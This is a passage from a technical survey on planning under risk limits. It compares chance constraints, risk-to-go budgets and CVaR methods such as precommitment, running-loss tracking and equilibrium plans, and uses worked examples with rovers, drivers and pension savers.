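Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, use neither the price nor the extra number. Their motivating case is an underwater vehicle exploring an ocean on Europa, a moon of Jupiter, where the risks and rewards depend on every sample the vehicle has taken. They derive a condition that a planner can check for one history at a time without knowing the rest of the plan. If every history passes, the whole plan meets its failure limit. The condition is stricter than necessary, so the planner may reject the best plan, but the average loss was a few percent on problems small enough to solve exactly. The planner handled a problem with about 3.5 × 10¹³ states in three minutes.

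All of these methods need a reliable model, because the agent can observe only whether it has failed, not how much of its allowance it has used. Suppose the first step in the earlier example has a true failure probability of 8%, but the model estimates 5%. The agent then accepts another 5.26% and fails in 12.8% of episodes, even though it updated its allowance correctly. Errors about rare branches can do more damage. Suppose failure is limited to 1% and the model predicts a sensor fault once in 1,000 episodes. A plan may then accept certain failure after the fault, because this uses only a tenth of the limit. If the fault really happens once in 50 episodes, that branch alone brings the failure probability to 2%.

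### Permission to fail in unlikely branches

The sensor fault and the lottery win are unlikely, so the agent can grant them large allowances while using little of its own. An agent with a failure limit δ can give an allowance of 1 to any next state whose probability is at most δ, provided the other branches are safe enough.

Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, call this "stochastic self-destruction". In their example, a rover chooses between two cave tunnels. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but has a 0.5 probability of being rocky, and rocks cause 10 units of wheel damage. Tunnel B has no rocks. Expected damage must not exceed 5, and the rover has a sensor that detects whether tunnel A is rocky with 80% accuracy. The expected damage in A is 8 after a "rocky" reading and 2 after a "clear" one. The average is 5, so the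 best plan is to enter A whatever the sensor shows. Randomising does not help, because this plan already meets the limit and has the highest expected reward. The risk-to-go after a "rocky" reading is 8, so a rover that carries this allowance forward still enters A.

Ho and colleagues concede that the behaviour is "mathematically correct". The designer set a limit on average damage over episodes, and the plan meets it. A rover without a sensor would also enter tunnel A, with the same expected damage, and nobody would say that it destroyed itself. This defence is fair for a fleet operator who cares only about the total repair bill, but poor for a passenger, who gains nothing from the low risk of drives that went differently. It also doesn't justify ignoring useful information. Avoiding A after a rocky reading would cut the expected damage from 5 to 1, but the agent isn't rewarded for staying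 below the limit. A designer who wants less damage than the limit allows also has to include a penalty for damage in the objective.

A limit on the probability that an episode ever fails has a related weakness, because it gives the agent no reason to be careful after a failure. A robot that has hit one obstacle may stop avoiding the others. Schmid and Fochesato call the policies that such limits produce "controversial" for many applications. Ayton and Williams avoid this problem by ending the mission at the first failure.

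The designer can rule out these plans by adding a cap for each state. In the Bellman equation, r′(x′) may not exceed the cap. Any cap below 1 makes the lottery winner save, which lowers satisfaction from 14 to 12. Where no plan can meet the cap, as in one branch of Haviv's example, the designer can raise it to the lowest achievable risk, so the agent must take the safest option available. The limit on the whole episode still applies.

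Ho and colleagues use a stricter version. After every history, the expected cost so far plus the expected cost still to come must stay within the original limit. Without discounting, the allowance starts at the limit and falls by the expected cost of each action, so an unlikely event never increases it. They prove that some deterministic plan is then optimal, if any plan is admissible, and that it remains optimal under re-planning. They tested six planning algorithms, including their own, on six tasks. The table shows three of the algorithms, and a run overspends if this running allowance becomes negative:

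| Task | Limit at the start only: runs that overspent, reward | Same planner, re-planning with the running allowance: runs that overspent, reward | Limit after every history: reward (no run overspent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave, simplified | 51%, 12.00 | 0%, 6.12 | 10.00 |
| Tiger behind a door | 75%, −1.69 | 14%, −2.98 | −5.75 |
| Rock sampling, small | 51%, 10.43 | 78%, 1.68 | 6.52 |
| Rock sampling, medium | 41%, 11.98 | 18%, 9.64 | 11.77 |
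| Rock sampling, large | 36%, 10.78 | 20%, 11.17 | 6.61 |
| Tunnels | 50%, 1.61 | 31%, 1.22 | 1.03 |

The first planner had to keep only its average cost within the limit, and the runs that exceeded the limit show how often it used that freedom. They don't show that it broke its own limit, since its average cost was never more than 4% above the limit and was only about half of it in the small rock-sampling task. Ho and colleagues call the rewards under the stricter rule competitive, but that holds mainly for the medium rock-sampling task. In the small and large versions and in the tunnels, the reward was more than a third lower, perhaps partly because their algorithm had only 300 seconds to search.

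The middle column shows the danger of adding bookkeeping to an existing planner. In the simplified cave, the first plan counts on a large allowance after a rocky reading. An agent that deducts costs but does not grant that extra allowance has to give up the plan halfway and earns 6.12, whereas an agent that planned for the stricter rule from the start earns 10.

### Controllers that re-plan at every step

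Most robots that re-plan optimise over a short horizon instead of solving a Bellman equation with an extra state, and they need a rule for setting the risk limit in each new problem. *Stochastic Neural Signed Swept Volume for Real-time Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, a 2026 paper on robot arms, puts a chance constraint in each short problem. By itself, this does not bound the probability of a collision over the whole task. *Adaptive Risk-Certified Event-Triggered Replanning for Dynamic Navigation* (2026) splits a risk budget for the horizon ahead among obstacles and future time steps, and uses it to decide when a robot should replace its current plan. Ayton and Williams note that short-horizon planning ignores the risk of later actions. A plan can meet its limit up to the horizon and still leave the agent in a state with no safe continuation.

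The simplest way to limit risk over the whole task is to divide the allowance δ in advance. If each of N steps has a failure probability of at most δ/N, the probability of at least one failure is at most δ, however the failures depend on each other. Wang and Gros object that this becomes very strict on long missions. With 100 steps and a 10% limit, each step may fail with probability only 0.1%. This is about right if failures at different steps are independent, but a car that drifts over a line usually stays over it for many steps, and the rule counts each step as a separate failure. *Provably Safe Trajectory Generation for Manipulators Under Motion and Environmental Uncertainties* (2026) applies the same idea to planning cycles. The designer guesses an upper bound on the number of cycles, and the planner limits the risk of each cycle so that the total stays within the tolerance. The guarantee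 no longer holds if the task takes more cycles than the designer guessed, and part of the allowance goes unused if it takes fewer.

Wang and Gros carry the allowance forward instead. At each step, their controller simulates the previous plan from the current state to estimate the probability that the system stays safe until the end of the mission. The new plan's probability of staying safe must be at least γ times this estimate, where γ is a factor of at most 1 that the designer chooses for that step. The probability that the whole mission is safe is then at least the probability required of the first plan multiplied by all the factors.

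Wang and Gros's rule also gives the controller recursive feasibility, the guarantee that it will always find a plan that meets its constraints if it found one at the start, because the previous plan always meets them. Under a fixed limit, a gust can push the system into a state from which no plan is safe enough, so the solver finds no plan. However, the rule shares the weakness of risk-to-go. If a gust cuts the previous plan's probability of safety from 98% to 60%, a new plan needs only 59.4% with γ = 0.99, even if a much safer one exists.

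Wang and Gros tested their method on a simulated system that had to stay within bounds for eleven steps. The first plan had to be safe with probability 98%, and γ was 0.99 at each of the ten later steps, so the guarantee was 0.98 × 0.99¹⁰ = 88.63%. Of 100,000 simulated missions, 99.88% succeeded, so the controller used about 1% of its allowed failure probability. They attribute this to their handling of the chance constraint, which requires each plan to withstand every one of a large number of sampled disturbances. Their method tracks the remaining risk allowance exactly in theory, but this hardly mattered in the test because the failure rate was so far below the limit.

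*Distinguish or Homogenize* (Guo and Wang, 2026) presents a planner that sets a strict limit on failure risk but keeps an incomplete account of it. The planner is for agents that must recover from a fault with few resources left and without knowing which fault has occurred. In the opening example, an underground rescue robot has 14% of its battery left. It can spend 6% on finding out whether it faces methane or smoke, or the same 6% on opening ventilation doors, which makes one escape route safe in either case. At each decision point, the planner keeps the set of faults that are still plausible and considers only plans whose estimated failure probability is at most δ = 0.10 under every one of them. Among these, it picks the plan with the best worst-case chance of success. If no plan qualifies, it uses a fallback that is acceptable for all the plausible faults or, failing that, the least risky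 option.

The planner stayed within the 10% limit in all four test settings. Removing the fallback raised the failure rate to between 36% and 63%. A rival method that penalized failure had the highest success score in one setting but failed 32% of the time, which shows that a penalty doesn't guarantee the limit is met unless someone adjusts it until it is.

But Guo and Wang's planning rule applies the same δ to the remaining steps at each decision point, without deducting the risk of earlier steps. Their bound on the true failure probability adds the risk estimated for the plausible faults to the probability that the real fault is not among them. It covers only the plan that the agent finally deploys, not a robot that gets lost while still diagnosing. If diagnosis carries a 4% risk and the agent then deploys a plan with a 10% risk, the total is 13.6%. With the survivor's formula, the agent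 would accept only plans with a risk of at most 0.06/0.96 = 6.25%, which keeps the total within 10%. This correction is easy to add if the planner can estimate the risk of its diagnostic steps under each plausible fault.

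## Keeping the episode's tail risk by commitment or memory

Risk-to-go alone does not preserve a limit on episode CVaR. To keep such a limit, an agent must either stick to its first plan or remember something else about the episode. Alternatively, it can settle for the best plan that it will actually carry out.

### Committing to the first plan

At the start, a precommitted agent finds the policy with the lowest episode CVaR and keeps to it. On the congested road, this policy has an episode CVaR of 8.75.

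Gagne and Dayan compare the precommitted agent with a nested agent and with a fixed agent, which applies CVaR at the same level to what remains in every state. On their grid above a lava pit, with a level of 0.18, all three behave differently. The precommitted agent heads right from every cell, even in the bottom row, where any slip ends in the lava. An agent that started in the bottom row with the same level would leave on the left. The precommitted agent continues right because it evaluates CVaR from the top corner, where it started. Episodes that slip to the bottom row are already among the worst 18%, and continuing gives a better CVaR from the start than turning back. Gagne and Dayan describe this as taking risks "for the sake of its former self". The fixed agent turns back after a slip, and the nested agent leaves on the left at once. At much lower or higher levels, the three behave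 more alike.

A modified version of their decision tree widens the gap between the nested and precommitted agents. The agent can pay 4 at the start to avoid the rest of the tree. If it continues and reaches the second choice, it can now lose 5 if three successive events occur, each with probability 0.1. From the start, this loss has a probability of 1 in 10,000, so it barely affects the precommitted agent. But nested CVaR at 0.1 counts each 10% chance as a certainty, so the nested agent treats the loss of 5 as certain and pays 4 to avoid it.

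Gagne and Dayan also fitted the fixed agent to the choices of 792 people in a standard two-step gambling task. A risk-averse model described about 40% of the people better than a risk-neutral one, but the task is too short to show which of the three agents people resemble.

On the congested road, the plan needs only the current state, but *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) notes that, in general, the best policy for episode CVaR depends on the history. Suppose a driver has a 0.5 probability of meeting a delay that costs 10, and reaches the same junction either way. From there, the main road costs 4 for certain, while a shortcut costs 12 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 3.

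| After no delay | After a delay | Episode CVaR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| main road | main road | 14 |
| shortcut | shortcut | 13.5 |
| shortcut | main road | 14 |
| main road | shortcut | 13 |

A delayed driver is in the worst half of episodes whatever happens next, so only the average travel time matters, and the shortcut has the lower average. A driver who was not delayed can still stay out of the worst half by taking the main road. A rule that depends only on the current junction can't send the first driver down the shortcut and the second down the main road. A precommitted agent therefore has to store its plan and remember enough of its history to follow it.

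### Remembering the loss so far

Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that a single number can replace the history. Their method starts from the minimisation formula for CVaR, τ + E[(X − τ)+]/α, which for a fixed τ leaves only an expectation to minimise. Dynamic programming therefore works, provided the state also records the loss so far. Let b be τ minus the loss so far, so that b is the part of the threshold still unspent. Then

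V(x, b) = min over u of E[V(x′, b − c)],

where c is the loss in the current step, and V at the end of the episode is the amount by which b has fallen below zero. The lowest episode CVaR is the minimum over τ of τ + V(x₀, τ)/α, where x₀ is the starting state. If the problem discounts later losses, the agent also divides b − c by the discount factor at each step, which restates the remaining threshold in the next step's money. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) uses this form.

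With τ = 10, a delayed driver reaches the junction with b = 0, where the expected excess is 4 on the main road and 3 on the shortcut. A driver without a delay arrives with b = 10, where the expected excess is 0 on the main road and 0.5 on the shortcut. The driver therefore takes the shortcut only after a delay, as in the best plan.

The congested road has no early losses, so b equals τ when the driver sees the traffic. Solving the problem for several values of τ gives:

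| τ | Best speed if clear, expected excess | Best speed if congested, expected excess | τ + E[(X − τ)+]/0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | fast, 2 | fast, 6 | 10 |
| 4 | slow, 1 | fast, 4 | 9 |
| 5 | slow, 0 | fast, 3.75 | 8.75 |
| 6 | slow, 0 | fast, 3.5 | 9.5 |
| 8 | slow, 0 | slow, 2 | 10 |

The minimum is 8.75, at τ = 5. A driver who re-plans in congestion with τ still at 5 compares 3.75 for driving fast with 5 for driving slowly, and keeps the original plan.

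When τ is between 6⅔ and 10, the last column stays at 10, so a search that starts at τ = 8 and tries only nearby values finds no improvement and returns the plan to drive slowly on both kinds of road. Searching the whole range of possible total losses avoids this. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), which is about training agents on human judgements when some are corrupt, restricts τ to such a range. It also notes that the agent gains nothing by randomising, because for a fixed τ the objective is just an expectation.

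V does not depend on α, so the agent solves the Bellman equation once for all levels and changes only the starting τ. A poor choice of τ can make the formula overestimate the policy's true CVaR, but never underestimate it.

If the agent minimises another cost and CVaR is only a limit, it needs to track a risk-to-go alongside b. With τ fixed, the limit CVaR ≤ d becomes E[(X − τ)+] ≤ α(d − τ). The risk-to-go can track this limit because it applies to an expectation. In the road example, with d = 9 and τ = 5, the risk-to-go starts at 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the plan uses 1.875 of it. In congestion it becomes 2 + 3.75 − 1.875 = 3.875, which permits driving fast but not driving slowly.

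Learning from samples is harder than solving the equation because the agent receives its only penalty at the end of the episode. For this reason, *Reward Redistribution* proposes a transformed process and a different Bellman operator. A simple way to spread the penalty is to penalize each step by the amount it adds to the excess over τ, since these penalties sum to the final excess.

Most episodes also never exceed τ, so at a level of 0.05, a method that learns only from the tail ignores 19 episodes in 20. Greenberg and colleagues named this "blindness to success", and *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* reviews some remedies. One method mixes the policy with a risk-neutral one, which works mainly when the two agree in most states. Return capping instead keeps every episode and counts any total loss below the VaR as equal to the VaR.

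### Learning the whole distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning trains a network to predict the full distribution of the total loss from each state, not just its mean. The fixed agent uses these predictions to pick the action with the lowest CVaR in each state, and it slows down in congestion. Cherrat and colleagues point out that such an agent does not optimise the episode measure or, in general, any objective that one could state.

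The remedy is again to add the running loss to the state. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) calls this total the stock. Its method learns a distribution for each pair of state and stock, then tries a grid of starting stocks. The paper proves that the CVaR of the resulting policy is within 4ε of the best possible, for a chosen tolerance ε. Lim and Malik had found that the distributions are enough by themselves when some policy that depends only on the ordinary state is optimal for episode CVaR. An agent can then recover the optimal behaviour from that policy's predicted losses, but no such policy exists at the junction.

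Cherrat and colleagues apply the idea to hedging, where the running profit or loss "carries the commitment made at inception". They learn the distribution of a hedge's result once and choose the risk measure afterwards, which suits a trading desk that reports CVaR at several levels and revises its limits. For a weighted average of CVaRs, the agent needs a separate τ for each level but only one running total. In their tests, direct policy search came within 2% of reference solutions from dynamic programming.

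### Remembering a risk level

The running loss can grow without bound, and several researchers have considered a grid over it too inefficient in practice. A risk level is more attractive to remember because it always lies between 0 and 1. In Gagne and Dayan's original decision tree, the agent reaches the second choice with probability 0.1 and the outcomes there are worse than the alternative, so the episodes that reach it are exactly the worst 10%. An agent that starts with a level of 0.1 should therefore use a level of 1 there, which means minimising the expected loss. The gamble has an expected loss of −0.7, so the agent gambles as planned.

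Pflug and Pichler proved the general rule, which Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, turned into an algorithm. For a fixed policy with no loss in the current step,

CVaR_y(X) = max over ξ of Σ P(x′) ξ(x′) CVaR_{yξ(x′)}(X | x′),

where each weight ξ(x′) lies between 0 and 1/y, and the weights average 1. This is the adversary of episode CVaR, working one step at a time. It multiplies the probability of x′ by ξ(x′), and the level in x′ becomes yξ(x′), which records how much of its cap is left. For the plan to drive slowly on the clear road and fast in congestion, a starting level of 0.5 becomes 0.25 in congestion and 0.75 on the clear road, and the rule gives the same 8.75 as before.

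Chow and colleagues then let the agent choose its action inside this recursion:

V(x, y) = min over u of { c(x, u) + β max over ξ of Σ P(x′) ξ(x′) V(x′, yξ(x′)) }.

The method seemed sufficient because the rule for a fixed policy is correct, each round of value iteration shrinks the error by the factor β, and interpolating between a limited number of levels adds only a bounded error. Chow and colleagues concluded that one run gives the optimal policy for every level and every starting state. Later work, including some on motion planning for automated vehicles, built on the algorithm.

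Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the recursion can fail once the agent uses it to choose actions, however fine the grid of levels. The congested road is also a counterexample. Suppose the driver goes slowly on the clear road, and let the adversary give congestion a level ℓ, which leaves 1 − ℓ for the clear road:

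| Level in congestion | Slow in congestion | Fast in congestion | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.25 | 8.75 | 6.25 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| 2/3 | 8.33 | 8.33 | 8.33 |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Highest value | 10 | 8.75 | 8.33 |

In the real problem, the driver chooses a plan, and the adversary then picks the worst level for that plan. Slow driving in congestion gives a CVaR of 10 and fast driving gives 8.75, so the best CVaR is 8.75. In the recursion, the adversary picks a level first, and the driver then picks the better speed for that level, which gives 8.33. Letting the driver also change speed on the clear road gives the same value. No plan has an episode CVaR as low as 8.33, so the recursion underestimates the lowest risk the driver can achieve.

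The remembered level doesn't identify the right speed either. At a level of 2/3, both speeds have a CVaR of 10 in congestion. If the program breaks the tie in favour of driving slowly, the episode CVaR is 10. A small change in the costs would not remove the tie, because the lower of the two values peaks where the two columns cross, and the change only moves that crossing.

In Hau and colleagues' example, half the episodes gain 10. In the other half, the agent can do nothing or take a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and gains 100 otherwise. At a level of 0.5, the recursion gives a CVaR of −4, but the lowest achievable value is 0. They also prove that the same kind of recursion works for VaR. A VaR limit is a chance constraint, and the agent divides the permitted probability of exceeding the limit among the next states, as it does with risk-to-go. The division and the actions serve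 the same goal, so their order doesn't matter, whereas with CVaR an adversary makes the division.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced the failure to how the recursion evaluates a policy. They study another example from Hau and colleagues, in which half the episodes gain 200. In the other half the agent chooses between three actions:

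- a big bet, which gains 600 with probability 0.75 and loses 600 otherwise,
- a small bet, which gains 400 or loses 100 with equal probability,
- doing nothing.

At a starting level of 0.5, the recursion gives a CVaR of −100 and selects doing nothing, whose actual CVaR is 0. The small bet is best, with a CVaR of −50, but an agent that chooses by its remembered level never takes it, because at every level either doing nothing or the big bet has a lower CVaR. CVaR at a given level measures each action against that action's own VaR, whereas the running-loss method measures every action against the same τ. With τ = −200, the expected excess is 200 for doing nothing, 200 for the big bet and 150 for the small bet, so an agent that remembers its running loss correctly chooses the small bet.

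The false −100 arises, according to Godbout and Durand, because the recursion never evaluates doing nothing at the level where it looks worst. The worst half of episodes under "do nothing" consists of all the episodes in which the agent had a choice, which corresponds to a level of 1 in that state. But the policy makes the big bet at a level of 1 and does nothing only at levels up to 0.5. Godbout and Durand prove that this error can only make a policy look safer than it is. The error doesn't occur if the policy ignores the level, so the recursion still works for evaluating an ordinary policy.

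They also prove that no single policy based on the state and the level can be optimal for every starting level. The best action is to do nothing for a starting level of 0.25, make the small bet for 0.5 and make the big bet for 0.75. In all three cases the level is 0.5 when the choice is reached, so the policy would need three different actions for the same state and level. The running-loss method distinguishes these cases because their thresholds are 0, −200 and −600.

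The result also affects Gagne and Dayan's simulations, because they computed the precommitted agent's plan on the grid with the method of Chow and colleagues, using 21 levels. That plan may therefore not be the best one.

### A plan that later selves will carry out

An agent can also accept that it will re-plan and account for this from the start. This approach, which goes back to Strotz, treats the agent at each later time as a separate player with its own objective. A plan is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if no player can do better by changing its own action while all later players follow the plan. *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time* (2016) extends Björk and Murgoci's discrete-time theory to continuous time. *Variance strikes back* (2025) applies this approach to games between several people, each of whom also plays against their own later selves.

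With a finite number of steps, the agent can find an equilibrium by working backwards. The last self picks what it prefers, and each earlier self does the same, taking the later choices as given. In continuous time, a choice at a single instant has no effect on the outcome, so *Here, there and everywhere* (2026) considers a self that deviates for a short time and then returns to the plan. Roughly, the plan is an equilibrium if the gain from deviating is negligible compared with the length of the deviation. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) proves that an equilibrium exists for a broad class of agents with inconsistent discounting, but adds that it isn't always clear that an agent should play one.

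On the congested road, both selves who see the traffic prefer to drive slowly, so the equilibrium is to always drive slowly, with an episode CVaR of 10. The fixed agent does the same. Foresight helps only if an earlier self can act on it, as it can for the investor who chose between a safe asset and one that doubles or halves. An equilibrium investor knows that the later self will hold only the safe asset, so it compares one period of risk with none. Putting half the money in the risky asset scores 0.9375 and putting none in it scores 1, so this investor never buys the risky asset.

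Forsyth (2020), in *Multiperiod Mean Conditional Value at Risk Asset Allocation*, measured the price of equilibrium for a more realistic saver. The saver pays $20,000 a year into a pension for 30 years and divides it each year between American shares and short-term government bonds. Forsyth fitted the model to market data from 1926 to 2017 and adjusted the strategies so that the median final wealth was about the same, at $1.07 to $1.08 million:

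| Strategy | Average final wealth in the worst 5% of cases | Average final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | $683,000 | $2.43 million |
| 40% in shares every year | $598,000 | $1.16 million |
| Equilibrium | $530,000 | $1.34 million |

The equilibrium figures come from a coarser calculation, but Forsyth estimates that an exact one would give at most about $540,000 in the worst 5% of cases. The equilibrium saver therefore does worse in those cases than one who simply follows a fixed rule.

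Forsyth also proves a result that helps explain this. If the saver invests one lump sum and adds nothing later, the share that the equilibrium plan puts into the risky asset depends only on the date, not on how the investment has gone. Each later self measures CVaR afresh from its current wealth, and doubling that wealth doubles every possible outcome. With yearly payments, Forsyth expects wealth to matter only weakly once the savings are large compared with the payments still to come. The precommitted saver compares final wealth with a fixed threshold of about $807,000, which serves as τ. This saver can take less risk when the savings are on course to end near the threshold, and more when they are far above or below it.

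The precommitted saver can also re-plan safely if the threshold stays at the value computed at the start. Forsyth shows that the first plan then remains optimal for an objective that combines the expected shortfall below the threshold with a small weight on average wealth. A saver who recalculates the threshold each year abandons the plan.

### Restarting without the memory

The four methods differ most when something interrupts the agent. Suppose the driver's computer restarts each time the car enters congestion, and keeps only the model of the road and the level of 0.5:

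| Method | Finds the lowest episode CVaR? | What the agent adds to the state | Episode CVaR on the road, without restarts | With restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted plan | Yes, if the first calculation is exact | The plan, and in general the history | 8.75 | 10 |
| Running loss | Yes, up to the grid for b and τ | One number without a natural bound | 8.75 | 10 |
| Risk level | Not in general | One number between 0 and 1 | 8.75 or 10, depending on the tie | 10 |
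| Equilibrium plan | No | Nothing | 10 | 10 |

An agent that has lost its memory solves the problem again from congestion, at level 0.5, and so drives slowly. Very little memory is enough to prevent this. If the running-loss agent keeps τ = 5 through the restart, it drives fast and the episode CVaR is still 8.75.

At the junction, the driver needs the running loss as well as τ. A delayed driver who restarts with τ = 10 but a running loss of zero behaves as if there had been no delay and takes the main road. If this happens after every delay, the episode CVaR rises from 13 to 14. A driver who has forgotten the running loss may be able to recover it from a clock or a receipt. Forsyth's saver can read it from the account balance, so the saver only has to write down the threshold.

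A risk level is harder to recover, because no instrument measures it. To recompute it, the agent would need a log of every state it has passed through and would have to repeat its calculations in the same order. A precommitted agent can continue from a plan saved on disk, unless the plan depends on history the agent has lost. An equilibrium plan depends only on the current state and the time, so a restarted agent can recompute the same plan if it breaks ties the same way.

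## Whether an agent should be required to be time consistent

An agent that keeps to an episode CVaR limit, by commitment or by memory, sometimes takes the action with the higher CVaR in the state it has reached. Rudloff and colleagues see this as a reason to reject such plans, and they call time consistency "one basic requirement" for good decisions. The case for the requirement has three premises: an agent's judgements at different times should agree, a plan's value depends only on what the agent will carry out, and the recursion makes the problem solvable.

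### When every later judgement agrees

Someone who knows that they will find X safer than Y tomorrow, whatever happens, seems to have no reason to prefer Y today. Such a preference can also cost money. In the earlier example, X's CVaR at level 0.5 is 10 in both of tomorrow's states but 12.5 today, and the loss from Y is always 11. An agent that chooses by CVaR takes Y today. Tomorrow, in either state, it would pay 0.5 to swap Y for X, because 10.5 is less than 11. It then has X plus a fee of 0.5, which is worse in every outcome than taking X at the start.

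Roorda and Schumacher object that a risk figure for a future state, however well chosen, contains too little information to determine today's risk. Today's figure of 12.5 counts the 20s in state U but none of the zeros there, whereas tomorrow's figure of 10 averages the 20s and the zeros. A certain loss of 10 in U would also get a figure of 10 tomorrow, so today's risk, which depends on the difference between these two losses, can't be calculated from that figure alone.

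This objection is strong when the limit concerns the total for the episode. It is weaker when tomorrow's figure is an amount due, such as capital that a bank must post, because the bank has to plan for that amount. The swap also works only against an agent that recalculates CVaR at each step. An agent that keeps a threshold of 11 refuses the swap in U, where X may cost 20.

### Acceptance, rejection and sequential consistency

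A designer can require less than full time consistency. *Characterization and construction of sequentially consistent risk measures* (Bignozzi and Tsanakas, 2013) studies two requirements that consider only whether a loss is within a limit. Together they make up the weaker rule that Weber studied. Under acceptance consistency, a loss within the limit in every state tomorrow is within it today, and under rejection consistency the same holds for a loss over the limit. A measure with both properties is sequentially consistent, and the risk it assigns today always lies between the lowest and highest risk it could assign tomorrow.

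Two of their examples, with gains written as negative losses, show what these rules forbid. Both have six equally likely outcomes in two groups of three, and the holder learns the group tomorrow. The risk today is CVaR at 2/3, the average of the worst four outcomes, and the limit is zero.

| Losses in the first group | Losses in the second group | Risk today | Risk tomorrow, by group |
|---|---|---|---|
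| 10, −12, −14 | 20, −22, −22 | 1 | −1 and −1 |
| 10, −12, −20 | 14, −22, −22 | −2 | 10 and 14 |

The top row breaks acceptance consistency. Tomorrow's risk is again CVaR at 2/3, which is now the average of the worst two outcomes in the group. The holder has to set aside 1 today, although neither group will require any capital tomorrow.

The bottom row uses a different rule for tomorrow and breaks rejection consistency. The adversary keeps all the distributions it could use today, conditioned on the group. It can put so much weight on the other group that, given this group, the worst outcome is certain. The holder may withdraw 2 today but must then add 12 or 16 tomorrow. Bignozzi and Tsanakas consider this the more dangerous failure for a regulator, since the holder may be unable to raise the money.

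CVaR at the same level on both dates is rejection consistent. Today's adversary can leave the probabilities of the groups unchanged and do within each group what tomorrow's adversary would do, so today's CVaR is at least the average of tomorrow's. This choice is not acceptance consistent, and no other measure for tomorrow gives both properties. Suppose that in each of two equally likely states, a loss is 20 with probability 0.25 and otherwise zero. The earlier argument that tomorrow's risk must be 20 in state U used only a loss with zero risk in both states, so it also applies under sequential consistency. Tomorrow's risk would have to be 20 in both states, but today's CVaR at level 0.5 is 10.

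Bignozzi and Tsanakas therefore change the measure used at the start. Today's adversary may use only distributions that tomorrow's adversary could also use from each state onward. For the robot with two brakes, this version of CVaR at 0.05 gives 0.05, the same as episode CVaR, whereas nested CVaR gives 1. So a designer can rule out predictable changes of verdict without the compounding that makes nested CVaR so cautious. The drawback, according to Roorda and Schumacher, is that working backwards requires a value for each state at every level of risk aversion, instead of a single value per state.

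Sequential consistency does not stop an agent from changing its plan. On the congested road, the modified CVaR at 0.5 is 8.5 for driving slowly if clear and fast if congested, and 10 for always driving slowly, so the driver initially prefers the first plan. But the measure applied in congestion has not changed, so a driver who re-plans there still slows down. These rules constrain how a fixed plan is assessed, but not how plans are compared.

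### Plans that nobody will carry out

Rudloff and colleagues argue that planning several steps ahead helps because later decisions can respond to news, but that the agent gets this benefit only if it makes the decisions it planned. If it won't, its first decision is also a mistake. Their investor buys the risky asset in the first period partly because of a later gamble that they will refuse.

The damage from time inconsistency depends on the horizon, so testing only short episodes could mislead a designer. With a weight of 0.9 on the worst 5% of cases, the gap between the plan and the decisions actually taken is zero for up to five periods but reaches 63% at ten. With a weight of 0.1, the gap never exceeds 0.12%.

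Forsyth argues that "we cannot dismiss precommitment policies out of hand" because whether an agent abandons its plan depends on the criterion it uses later. A saver who keeps the original wealth threshold also keeps to the plan. Forsyth cites Cong and Oosterlee on the mean-variance version of the problem, where the precommitted strategy uses a fixed target and the time-consistent one uses a fixed attitude to risk. Forsyth finds the fixed target more natural. Someone with a billion dollars may worry about ending below 50 million, and someone with one million about ending below 500,000, so the level people fear is not a constant share of their current wealth.

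Forsyth's saver pays in $600,000 over thirty years. In the worst 5% of cases, only the precommitted plan returns more than that on average. The equilibrium plan does worse than a constant 40% in shares at every wealth level below the median. Forsyth judges both plans by the distribution of final wealth as seen from the start, so precommitment was bound to do well. That criterion does not as easily explain why the equilibrium plan did worse than the constant rule.

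Rudloff and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can follow the first-stage equations throughout, but note the possible objection that the later objective then makes no economic sense. This objection seems wrong for a pension target, since the saver can explain what the target is for. It is fairer for the congested road, where the threshold of 5 is the cost of a road the driver is not on.

### When the model turns out to be wrong

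Forsyth's simulations use the same market model that produced the plans, so they do not test how well commitment performs when the model is wrong. Suppose the driver in congestion learns that the probability of the cost of 20 is 0.5 instead of 0.25. If the driver still goes fast as planned, the episode CVaR is (0.25 × 20 + 0.25 × 5)/0.5 = 12.5, whereas slowing down gives 10.

A driver who has committed to the threshold τ = 5, and not to the actions, adapts correctly, because the expected excess over 5 is now 7.5 for driving fast and 5 for driving slowly. But the threshold also depends on the model. If the driver hears that the clear road would have cost 8 at either speed but keeps τ = 5, driving fast still looks better, and the episode CVaR is 11 instead of 10. The right threshold is now 8. To find it, the agent has to solve the original problem again from the initial state with the corrected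 model, then continue from its current state.

Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, raise a broader objection to requiring time consistency in continual learning, where an agent operates indefinitely in a changing environment. They require that the agent can compute its risk from a finite memory, and that new observations never stop influencing that risk. A static measure over an endless future needs infinite memory, and one with a fixed end date leaves out everything after that date. They claim that nested measures fail too, because under time consistency future observations cannot change how risky one loss is relative to another.

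The claim about nested measures is mistaken. Suppose one loss is 20 if it rains and zero otherwise, with even odds, and another is always 12. Judged by expected loss, the first is safer today (10 against 12) and riskier once it rains (20 against 12), yet the expectation is time consistent. Time consistency forbids a reversal only if it would happen whatever the agent learned. A changing environment does invalidate the model behind the nested calculation, but any other calculation that uses the model has the same problem.

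Rojas and Lee propose to average the risk of each step's reward over the long run and to estimate it from a recent window. In their tests, agents that minimised this average risk, measured by CVaR, adapted when the experimenters changed the CVaR level or the rewards. The measure only has to satisfy local time consistency, which is the ordinary definition restricted to some stretch of time, or a version of it that allows an error of up to ε. Their definition rules out very little, because it requires only that some such stretch exist, and a single step at which the agent learns nothing qualifies. The requirement would be useful if the designer fixed the stretch in advance, for instance from one scheduled review of the risk limit to the next.

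### Solving the problem backwards

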